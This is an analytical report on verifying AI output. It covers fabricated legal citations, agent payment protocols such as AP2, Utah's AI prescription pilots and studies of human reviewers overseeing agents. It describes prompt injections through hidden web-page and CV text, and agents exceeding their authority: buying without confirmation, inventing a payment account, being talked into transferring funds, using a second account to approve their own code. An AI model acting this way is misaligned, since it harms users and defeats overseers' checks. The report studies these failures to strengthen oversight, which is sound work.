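New cases have fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Robert reports 117 for the fourth quarter by late November, a pace that would bring the quarter's total to about 200. Charlotin credits better AI tools and thinks invented cases are not a major problem overall. He may be right, but recent figures tend to rise as researchers find more decisions, and courts rule weeks or months after a filing.

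In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) has reached 100 entries, 64% of them from people without a lawyer. The list includes suspected and disputed cases, and Lee warns that an entry does not prove that anyone used AI. Lawyers make such mistakes too. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer in an internet search.

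### Why an opponent helps

Charlotin's database doesn't record who noticed each error, so it can't show how often opponents, judges or clerks found them. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* says opposing lawyers often find the errors and judges sometimes do. The research centre Stanford CIS analysed 114 American cases in which opponents, the court or both had identified the errors, but its analysis doesn't separate those found by opponents from those found by courts.

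It makes sense that opposing lawyers find many of the fake citations in court filings. A lawyer who proves that the other side's best precedent doesn't exist may win the argument, and sometimes gets paid for the work. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance dispute over fictitious citations and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in costs to opposing counsel. A journal referee gains almost nothing by finding a fake citation. Rival researchers might enjoy finding one, but they usually see the paper only after publication.

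*Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in New York, shows why someone other than the submitter needs to check a filing. The claimant's lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Asking the submitter for proof didn't help, but the airline's lawyers and the judge could search court records themselves.

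An opponent may still miss a fake citation, stay silent about it or make the same mistake. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports a dispute in which lawyers on both sides had used AI and the judge removed them. Currier quotes a June 2026 ABA Journal article about courts that rebuked lawyers for failing to report an opponent's fake citations. In at least two cases, judges refused those lawyers legal fees or the ruling they wanted. Such decisions give lawyers another reason to check an opponent's citations, but also make them do work the other side should have done.

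Penalties for submitting fakes are often small. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 American entries that involved lawyers, and a sum of money in 158. The median sum was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, but some sums include the opponent's legal fees. Several courts said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had been honest once the problem came to light. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals court that only reminded a lawyer to take care, though a dissenting judge wanted sanctions.

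arXiv's one-year ban on authors is longer than the six-month suspension that one appeals court gave two lawyers in June 2026, although a lawyer who can't appear in court may lose far more. Neither penalty gives readers back the time they spent, and the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* recounts that a New York appeals court noted that opponents and judges may spend "countless hours" separating fact from fiction.

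### When the judge's order contains the fake

If neither the opponent nor the court checks a filing, an invented case can end up in a ruling. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) describes a Georgia judge's order siding with a party that appeared to rely on AI-invented cases. The order, which seems to be the first known ruling of its kind, was a false acceptance that benefited the winning side until a panel of appeals judges vacated it.

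Reason's *AI in Court* reports that a California appeals court upheld an order that cited nonexistent cases. One side's lawyer had introduced the cases, and neither the trial judge nor the lawyer for the side that appealed had spotted the error.

Two federal judges issued faulty rulings in 2025 and later withdrew them. Bloomberg Government reports that Senator Chuck Grassley publicly criticised both. According to Xira, a legal services site, members of their staff had used consumer AI products. The errors came from inside the court, and the judges had accepted their staff's drafts without adequate checks. *Should Lawyers Now Fact-Check Judges?*, an article by the law firm RumbergerKirk, points out that a convincing false citation can get past even a careful reviewer. Lawyers may also hesitate to tell a judge that the authorities the judge cited do not exist.

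### Real references that don't support the claim

Checking that a source exists doesn't show that it supports what the author wrote. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a filing that cited real decisions but included quotations that did not appear in them. After the lawyer learned of this, the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500.

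In an Oregon case that Vaquill describes, the lawyers deleted the fake cases but left the legal claims those cases had supposedly supported. The judge called it a coverup. The edited filing would pass software that only checks whether cited sources exist, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

Zhao and colleagues believe that real references with false claims attached are more common than invented ones. These false claims are also harder to count, because someone has to read the source and understand the claim. Computers can check formal proofs in mathematics, but in most areas no simple lookup can replace that reading. A fall in invented references could therefore mean that authors are more careful, or that their tools now find real titles but still misdescribe them.

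UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and that they have cited them accurately. The second check matters more and is much harder to enforce. Filers still need to do it when they use research tools that search legal databases. The library cites a 2025 study in which leading tools of this kind gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time.

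### Labelling instead of refusing

Deezer, a music streaming service, accepts AI-generated songs but labels them and keeps them out of its recommendations. In October 2026, when it announced a setting that lets listeners filter such music, the company said it received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks made up only 1–3% of streams. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reported almost 75,000 a day in April and the same share of streams. The company classed 85% of 2025 streams of AI tracks as fraudulent and did not pay for them. If that proportion still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks is well below 1% of all streams.

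The figures are not enough to credit the labels for this, because new uploads compete with decades of popular music, and most songs by unknown human artists also get very few plays. A fair test would compare new AI tracks with new human ones, or with AI tracks on a service that recommends them normally. Removing the tracks from recommendations and refusing to pay for fake streams probably matter more than the label, since they affect listeners who never read it and people who upload music only for money. All these measures depend on Deezer's detector, and any AI track it misses is treated as human.

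Still, the approach suits music. A bad song does almost no harm to listeners who skip it, and people who like AI music can still find it. If the detector wrongly flags a human musician's song, the musician loses reach and perhaps income, but the song stays available. Refusing every suspected track would harm that musician more and give listeners little extra protection.

A court can't treat an invented precedent this way, because the judge has to decide the case and the losing party bears the result. In court cases, labels become useful only after a check has failed. UNC Law Library describes how legal databases mark decisions that cite invented authority. The databases can't delete a court's ruling, so the mark serves as a warning to lawyers who might rely on it later.

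## Approval of payments, purchases and prescriptions

A bank that receives a payment order from an AI agent can quickly check that the card is real and the account has enough money. Finding out whether the cardholder wanted this particular purchase is much harder. Online payment systems have mostly assumed that a person pressed the "buy" button, which is no longer a safe assumption when an agent can press the button. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, replaces the button press with signed records of what the user asked for and what the agent is buying.

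### Following one purchase

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a user who tells an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The user won't be there when that happens, so the agent first repeats back what it thinks the user wants. The user confirms this on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software rather than a language model, and proves their identity, for instance with a fingerprint.

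The user's confirmation creates two signed records called mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate covers how it may pay. Both are "open" at this stage because they contain conditions rather than a finished order. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it stops matching if anyone changes the text. The open mandates also include the agent's public key, so another agent that obtained them could not use them.

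Suppose the price falls to $89. The shop draws up an order and signs it, and the agent signs "closed" mandates for that exact order. Under the v0.2 specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase then goes through these steps:

1. The agent sends the payment mandate to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the user's card details. The provider checks the order against the user's payment conditions, and the card network may do so too. If everything matches, the agent receives a credential it can pay with.
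2. The agent gives the shop this credential and the checkout mandate. The shop checks that the order is the one it signed and that it meets the user's conditions.
3. The shop's payment processor checks that the credential covers this order.
4. The user's bank approves or declines the payment. It may receive a signal that an agent is involved, and it can ask the user to confirm, for example in a banking app.
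5. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

If the user is present, the user sees the finished order and approves it directly.

| Acceptor | What it can verify | What it can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| User | The conditions or the order shown on the trusted surface | Whether something misled the agent earlier |
| Shop | That the order matches its own offer and the user's conditions | How the agent described the shoes to the user |
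| Credential provider and card network | That the agent may use this card, within the user's payment limits | What is in the order, because the payment mandate identifies it only by a code |
| Payment processor | That the credential covers this order | Whether the user would still want the shoes |
| Bank | The account, the available money and signs of fraud | What the user and the agent said to each other |

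AP2 requires ordinary code to do all the verification, even at a company that uses a language model to communicate with agents, so an agent can't get past a price limit by persuading the model to ignore it.

The acceptors' checks may not be independent, because one company can fill several or all of the roles, and any role can delegate its checks. If the company that runs the shopping agent also supplies the trusted surface and the wallet, a fault there could affect both of the first two approvals.

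### What a signature proves

If the $89 purchase passes every check, the signatures prove that someone with the user's credentials approved the conditions, that the shop offered these shoes at this price, that the agent named in the mandate placed the order, and that nobody altered the records afterward. Universal Commerce Protocol (2026), a shopping standard that works with AP2, has the agent's platform sign a copy of the order that already contains the shop's signature, so neither side can later pass off a different order as the one they agreed on.

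The purchase may still have been unwise. Another shop may have had the same shoes for $60, and AP2 provides no basis for stopping the sale if the user asked only for a price below $100.

The signatures also can't show that the user knew the facts. Suppose a product page contains hidden text telling agents that an old model is identical to the new one. The agent believes it and describes the old model to the user as the shoes they wanted. The user approves that description, the shop signs an accurate order for the old model, and every later check succeeds. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, 2026) makes the general point that AP2's signatures protect a transaction after signing, but not the messages and web tools that influenced the agent beforehand.

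Some instructions are also hard to turn into conditions that software can check. Another of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. Software can easily check the total price, but it can check "close to the main stage" only if someone has defined which seats count. If the shop is unsure, it can ask the user to come back and confirm, but it has some reason not to ask if it has unsold seats at the back.

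### Visa's and Mastercard's schemes

Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent with Google in March 2026 and they designed it to work with AP2, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, says that AP2 standardises how a user gives an agent permission, while Verifiable Intent standardises the proof of that permission. Verifiable Intent ties the user to a cryptographic key, often through their device, and lets a shop and a bank each see only the parts they need. It can also work without AP2.

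Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, applies earlier, before there is an order to check. An approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website so that the shop can distinguish it from an unknown bot. This mainly helps the shop decide which agents to admit, whereas Mastercard's scheme mainly helps a bank or shop establish what the user approved. A shop could reasonably want both, because an agent it admits can still buy the wrong thing.

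The schemes may become more similar. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, whose payments working group has chairs from Mastercard and Visa and is using the Google and Mastercard designs as a starting point.

Use of the AP2 payment protocol still seems limited. In late July 2026, *AP2*, a page by the website-scanning company Lumar, rated its adoption as "early pilots", with no upward trend. The Universal Commerce Protocol Blog, an unofficial site, reported in June that Visa had connected its agent payments to ChatGPT, which could bring such purchases to far more people. Determined thieves have had little chance to attack a system in early pilots, so a lack of reported fraud would still be weak evidence of its security.

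### Spending limits, second approvals and reversal

A spending limit restricts the damage without anyone having to judge the purchase. Eco, a payments company, lists the limits that an AP2 payment mandate can contain: a budget, permitted recipients and payment methods, a range of amounts, dates, and rules for repeat purchases. An agent limited to one purchase a week of up to $100 can still spend $5,200 in a year. Adding a total budget of $300 would stop it after three $100 purchases.

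Limits on amounts also depend on someone keeping track of earlier orders. AP2 forbids an agent to use the same open mandate for another order unless it has received a rejection for the previous one. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, and the specification elsewhere calls the agent a potential attacker. A credential provider would be wise to keep its own list of used mandates. Aviv notes that earlier researchers found replay attacks against AP2's first version, in which someone reuses a valid record. Aviv adds that v0.2 fixes some of the problems they found.

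Companies often require two people for large payments, one to enter the payment and another to release it. If an agent enters the payment, only one person is involved. An agent with access to both employees' accounts could enter and release the payment without either of them, much as the myNetwork agent used a second account to endorse its own code. The second approver also needs a separate source of information, such as a call to the supplier on a number the company already had.

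Delaying a payment gives people time to notice an error before the money leaves their account. Waiting a day to buy the shoes would do little harm, but waiting to buy the concert tickets, which the user wanted as soon as they went on sale, could mean missing the concert. A delay also only helps if the user gets a notification and reads it, so it seems best suited to large or unusual payments, which people are more likely to check.

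How easily a payment can be reversed depends heavily on the payment method. Cardholders can dispute a charge, and the card issuer can take the money back from the shop. AP2 began with cards, but its plans include instant bank transfers and digital currencies, which are usually much harder to recover once the recipient has them. Checks before payment therefore matter more for these methods.

Even a user who pays by card may not get the money back. US law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, but a purchase by an agent the holder appointed may not count as unauthorised. A signed mandate could weaken the user's case, because the shop can use it as evidence in a dispute, according to AP2's documentation. In the example with the old shoes, the shop would have a record of the user approving exactly what it delivered. The v0.2 specification explains how to verify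 these records but leaves the procedure for resolving disputes to others.

### Agents that mishandled money

In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen with his card for about $31, including delivery and other fees, without first getting his confirmation as it was supposed to. A spending limit might not have helped, since $31 is an ordinary amount for groceries. A shop that required its own proof of approval would have had a reason to stop the order.

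In spring 2025, Anthropic let its Claude model run a small office shop. The model sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, gave discounts to employees who talked it into them, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It could set prices without approval, and the organisers bore the shop's losses. A rule against selling below cost would have prevented some of these losses, and customers would have been safer if the model could only send them payment details from a fixed list.

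The largest loss of the three was in Freysa, an online game from November 2024 in which players paid to send messages to an AI agent that controlled a pot of digital currency. The agent had instructions never to release the money. One player persuaded it that its function for sending money was meant for receiving payments, and the agent transferred about $47,000. Most of the pot had come from the players' fees. The transfer depended only on the model's judgment, with no separate check on where the money was going.

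A journalist's test, a company experiment and a game are poor evidence of how often agents misspend money in ordinary use, but they show how different the failures can be. Fowler needed a confirmation the agent couldn't skip, while Freysa needed a rule the agent couldn't reinterpret. AP2's signed mandates could have helped with both if the shop or wallet had required them.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

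Another way to control an agent is to check everything at first and less as it builds a record. Utah is trying this with Nolla Health, whose AI has issued new acne prescriptions since October 2026. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot for adults that covers only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and excludes severe acne. The AI works from images of the face and structured medical information, and can choose only from treatments approved in advance. That list limits harm roughly as a spending limit does, because even a bad choice is a fairly mild treatment.

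The pilot has three stages. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every decision afterward. From then on, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

Accounts of the details differ. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company's blog post, reports that two physicians independently approve each of the first prescriptions and that the last stage uses a monthly 10% sample. It also reports that a physician will review every case that involves a side effect or that the system passes to a human. ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews in the second stage, whereas the company promised them at least weekly. With weekly rather than daily reviews, a patient could use a wrong prescription for six more days before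 anyone checks it.

To move to the next stage, the company must reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and get written approval from the state. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

### What 100 cases and a weekly sample can show

Even a first stage with no errors would leave considerable doubt about the AI's error rate. If a share p of prescriptions is wrong and errors occur independently, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)^n. An AI that gets 3% of prescriptions wrong would therefore have about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of getting through the first 100 patients without an error. With 95% confidence, 100 clean cases rule out an error rate above roughly 3%, and 500 clean cases rule out one above about 0.6%.

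These figures assume that the physicians notice every error. If they notice only half, the error rate could be nearly 6% even if they find no errors in 100 cases. Physicians who have just approved dozens of sensible prescriptions may well look less carefully at the next one.

The requirement for no serious adverse events is an even weaker check. Serious reactions to acne creams are presumably rare whoever prescribes them, so an error-prone system would probably pass with 100 patients too. A sample this small could also miss errors on rare conditions. If the AI misreads a condition that affects one patient in 300, there is only about a 28% chance that the first 100 patients include anyone who has it.

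The agreement target is better at separating good systems from bad ones. With one prescription per patient, 95% agreement allows five disagreements in 100. An AI with a true agreement rate of 90% would pass only about 6% of the time. But an AI with a true rate of 96%, close to the rate Nolla says its system has already achieved in real cases, would fail about one time in five. The state might therefore hold back a system that is good enough, which seems acceptable at this stage because patients still get their prescriptions from a physician.

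The weekly sample is much less sensitive. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong and a physician checks 20 a week, the chance of finding at least one error that week is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Reaching a 95% chance would take 15 weeks. The sample size here is illustrative, since the real number depends on how many prescriptions the AI issues. With a 10% sample, nine in ten wrong prescriptions would escape review however many the AI issued, except where a side effect or a referral to a physician triggered a review.

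This makes the sample a reasonable way to detect a large deterioration, such as a software update that makes one prescription in five wrong. A sample of 20 would then contain at least one error about 99% of the time. The sample offers individual patients little protection. The physicians could use the same hours better by choosing some cases deliberately, such as those with unclear images, and others at random to keep the overall estimate unbiased.

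### Other Utah pilots and who answers for mistakes

The Utah Department of Commerce has set stricter targets for Legion, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. It requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which a physician reviews before the renewals go out, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which physicians review afterward. Legion's first stage allows at most four disagreements in 250 cases, while Nolla's target would allow twelve. The lower risk of acne creams may justify the difference.

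The state's first pilot in this field, with Doctronic, also renews prescriptions. After about three months, it was still in the stage where a licensed practitioner authorises every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated its disagreements with clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. An outside team found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately. Physicians learn little about such weaknesses from reviewing ordinary cases, even in large numbers.

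The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides on the early data, reports that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with one another. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the AI's decisions were right. If doctors often differ on whether to renew a prescription, the AI can match their agreement rate without anyone knowing which decisions were best for the patients. Patient outcomes would be better evidence, and the state had scheduled most of that follow-up for later stages.

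The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately. It objected that the state had not consulted it, and warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Checking a sample of renewals may not reveal this problem, because each renewal can look correct even if nobody has examined the patient for two years. The state involved the board before the later Nolla launch.

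Nolla's physicians are also less independent than a bank or an opposing lawyer. The company's chief medical advisor belongs to the team that oversees the pilot, so the company is partly checking its own work. The state's approval between stages is a useful outside check, though it relies on the company's data.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes responsibility for harm clearer than AP2 does. It forbids Nolla to use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. Patients who suffer physical harm can still seek remedies under any law the agreement doesn't waive. But the state can waive only its own rules, and Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, questions whether the app is a medical device that needed federal review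 before the pilot began.

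## Experiments with human reviewers

How much Utah can learn from its first 100 AI prescriptions depends on what share of the errors the physicians notice. Ordinary review can't measure that share, because missed errors go unrecorded. Researchers can measure it in an experiment by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers miss.

### One request on four screens

Hossain and colleagues tested how much reviewers' decisions depend on what they see, using 960 decisions by 80 people. In their main example, the invoice request, an agent asks to send an auditor a file, report.csv, that contains raw rows although the user allowed only totals. Sending the file breaks no rule by itself and is harmful only because of how the agent made the file and what the user had forbidden.

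Each participant used one of four screens. The first was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a chronological log of all the agent's actions.

The fourth screen contained the same facts as the third but connected them. Just above the buttons, participants could read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. They still had to work out for themselves that this broke the user's restriction.

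| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, connected | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

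Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Between the first screen and the third, harmful approvals fell by 27 and legitimate approvals by five. Connecting the facts reduced harmful approvals by another ten, but this could be chance. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that connecting the facts reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point decrease to a 3.8-point increase.

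The fourth screen also made no difference in some of the hardest cases, where the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 of these harmful requests whether they saw the log or the connected version. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

The study had only 20 unpaid volunteers per screen. The researchers were testing a screen of their own design and did not publish their analysis plan beforehand. Participants saw only correct statements, so the study did not test whether a wrong statement in the same prominent place might lead people to approve something they would otherwise have questioned.

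### Blocking a request without asking anyone

The fourth screen needs software that can trace where a file's contents came from. Hossain and colleagues tested such a monitor separately, without human reviewers. It records the agent's actions, not the agent's own account of them, and gives each new file a list of the sources that went into it. For example, report.csv would keep its link to the raw invoice rows even if the agent renamed it. Before the agent sends anything, the monitor compares the file's history with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

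The monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Among 120 harmless actions, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice.

The researchers then let it block violations and unknowns automatically in tests with two agents. Harmful actions went through in 6 of 120 runs for one agent and 7 of 120 for the other, down from 52 and 58 without blocking. Each agent completed four fewer of the 120 harmless tasks. These results look much better than the human reviewers', though the cases were different and the agents ran on small, older models.

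The monitor also had a complete record of the agents' actions. With only part of the record, it caught 63.8% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86.2%, and one agent completed only 76.7% of its harmless tasks. A company can record what its own agent does, but a journal or an open-source maintainer receiving a stranger's work usually has no such record.

### Why rules set in advance let more through

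People might decide better if software asked them less often. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested one way to ask less often with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the user's tasks. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass, were overreach, meaning they went beyond the user's request.

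One group of 34 approved or denied every action. A second group of 44 decided only on actions that an AI model had passed to them. The remaining 35 set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The people who set rules blocked 39.6% of overreach, compared with 59.6% for those who decided on every action and 53.9% for those with the AI model. After adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 points less than the group that decided on every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with the AI group was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

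The rules blocked so little because most of them left the decision to a person. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions came back as prompts, and people approved 133 of them. Of the 148 overreach actions that took effect, 15 went ahead under "allow" rules, so blanket approval, a common factor in the reports of file damage, played only a small part here.

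Choosing "ask" was understandable, because a "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride and an "allow" rule would have let the agent buy the lounge pass. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked only overreach, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" because they couldn't know in advance what the agent would try to read. Yan describes this as a gap between having a preference and committing to a rule.

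That explains why the decisions came back, but not why people in the rules group then approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40.3% and 46.1% in the other groups. Part of the difference arose because people who had chosen "never" received no prompt, so those who did were more permissive. This can't explain most of it, since 60.4% of the rules group's overreach actions went ahead even counting those that a rule had settled. Everyone in the rules group who was asked about the mildest overreach, a call to the airport to confirm the flight, approved it. Without that call, the approval rates would still differ, at about 61% for the rules group and 32% and 40% for the others.

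Yan's study can't identify the cause. Perhaps people who had set rules felt they had already dealt with the risk. An excess of prompts is unlikely to be the cause, because the rules group received only 10.9 on average, and the group that decided on all 18 actions approved the least overreach. However, the study took about 11 minutes, too short to measure the approval fatigue of someone who answers prompts all day.

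The results for the second group are equally unfavorable to human review. The AI model referred all seven overreach actions and three necessary ones to people, who approved almost half of the overreach. Automatically blocking those ten actions would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions. The model judged only 18 actions, so this doesn't establish that it would do as well elsewhere.

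Overreach is milder than an attack, and some participants may have wanted the $12 travel insurance that the agent offered, unasked, to add. After the first random assignment, Yan recruited some people only for the rules group, but the result was similar without them. All three groups reported about the same sense of control, even though some blocked less overreach than others.

### Deceptive agents and false confidence

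In Yan's experiment, the prompts described the overreach openly. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, instead studied agents whose work looks normal but is misleading. They gave 303 people three tasks each, such as choosing the best job candidate with an agent that reads CVs. Every task contained an attack. In the hiring task, a hidden note in a CV made the agent rank that candidate higher. Participants did not know that the study was about security. Afterward, the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

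People given a single warning at the start noticed something 8.6% of the time and correctly identified the attack 2.7% of the time. A reminder beside every reply raised the share who noticed to 20.0%. An alert that interrupted them when the agent produced suspicious output and required them to acknowledge it raised the share to 25.0%.

The ranking of the warnings is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. The 8.6% appears to be a share of tasks, since the paper elsewhere classes 85 of the 303 people as having noticed an attack. The paper also gives two conflicting sets of group sizes. Because every task included an attack, there is no way to know how often people would have found a harmless agent suspicious. People who have just dismissed an alert also have an obvious reason to report something unusual, which makes 25.0% look even lower.

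The alerts worked best when the agent's output was easy to check. Noticing rose from 6.3% under the initial warning to 40% with alerts for a cover letter, and from 9.8% to 50% for a web search. Noticing reached only 15% for travel bookings and email, where people had to compare prices or look through messages. This fits the results from the four screens, since showing the file's history saved reviewers from having to look for it.

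Warnings can also reassure people. Participants who had missed an attack often said they trusted agents more afterward, especially if they had seen reminders or alerts. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Frequent warnings may have led these participants to think that the system was checking the agent for them.

A clearer display can have a similar effect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company checked answers from a web-browsing agent. The ordinary display listed the agent's steps beside screenshots. The new one listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, with links to the evidence and a green check mark for each requirement the agent reported meeting. Each person judged four answers with each display, and half the answers were wrong.

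Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary display and 37 of 48 with the new one. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one did not reduce false acceptance. The two extra correct judgments came from accepting good answers they would otherwise have refused.

When people found an error, they took 230 seconds with the new display, down from 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. Both differences are uncertain because the experiment had only 12 people. The interval for speed includes no effect, and the one for confidence only just excludes it.

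The green check marks may explain the added confidence. The display showed a check mark even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. In an earlier round of the same research, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable, and they found the fewest errors when shown a flowchart of that process. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong price from a page. The connected screen in the invoice study partly avoided this problem because it used the monitor's records instead of the agent's account and left the verdict to the reviewer.

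### Defects planted in code

Code should be easier to check than a travel plan because a programmer can run it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automated test in two, and passed every test but contained a hidden defect in the other two. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

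One task was to calculate a customer's balance from charges, refunds and cancelled payments. The agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had tried to check it. The failures happened at different points:

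| What happened | Failures |
|---|---|
| They relied only on the required test | 6 |
| They made a general check, such as rerunning the example or telling the agent to check its work | 23 |
| They tested for a different problem | 5 |
| They produced a result that exposed the defect but did not realise it | 5 |
| They found the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

More than half of the failures involved a general check, which was unlikely to expose the particular defect. A record of the session would show a person testing the code, and a repository record shows that someone commented, but a reader couldn't tell from either whether the check was any good. The reviewer's confidence doesn't help much in judging this either, since these participants were usually sure of code that was wrong, and Demir doubted his correct warning about the myNetwork code.

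People who fixed the hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task and those who didn't spent 5.8 minutes, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Programming skill made a clearer difference: beginners fixed 16.7% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

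Li and colleagues reached a different conclusion about expertise. Technical professionals noticed 6.8% of attacks under the initial warning, while other people noticed 9.6%, a result the paper calls an "expert's paradox". The gap is too small to support much of a theory. Skill probably helps more when the fault is in the code someone is examining than when it is in what the agent read beforehand.

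### Labels and AI reviews as a starting point

Many open-source projects ask contributors to disclose AI use, partly in the hope that reviewers will look more carefully. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants spent longer looking at the labelled passages, up to 60% longer for complex code. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, did not change.

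The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues did not score whether anyone found them, so it is still unclear whether a label helps reviewers catch more errors. Longer viewing time is only weak evidence that it does. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, eye movements did not reliably distinguish people who fixed a defect from those who missed it.

An AI review directs a person's attention, which can help or distract. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, 72 reviews and 48 planted problems in small programs. The AI reviews came from GPT-4, so the experiment is outdated as a test of what AI reviewers can find. Newer research sometimes relies on models of that age too. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), for example, compares human reviewers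 with GPT-4 Turbo. But the way the developers in the 2024 experiment used the reviews is still informative.

Reviewers started a third of the reviews with no comments and a third with GPT-4's comments. They started the rest with a complete list of the planted problems, which the researchers had written and presented as AI output.

| Starting point | Planted problems in the final review (median) | Average time | Different lines with comments, all reviews together |
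|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 42 minutes | 484 |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 56 minutes | 371 |
| Complete list | 100% | 57 minutes | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews already contained an average of 42% of the planted problems, so the developers who started from them added few others. They kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised and mostly commented on the lines it had pointed out. Developers without an AI review spread their attention more widely and differed in what they found.

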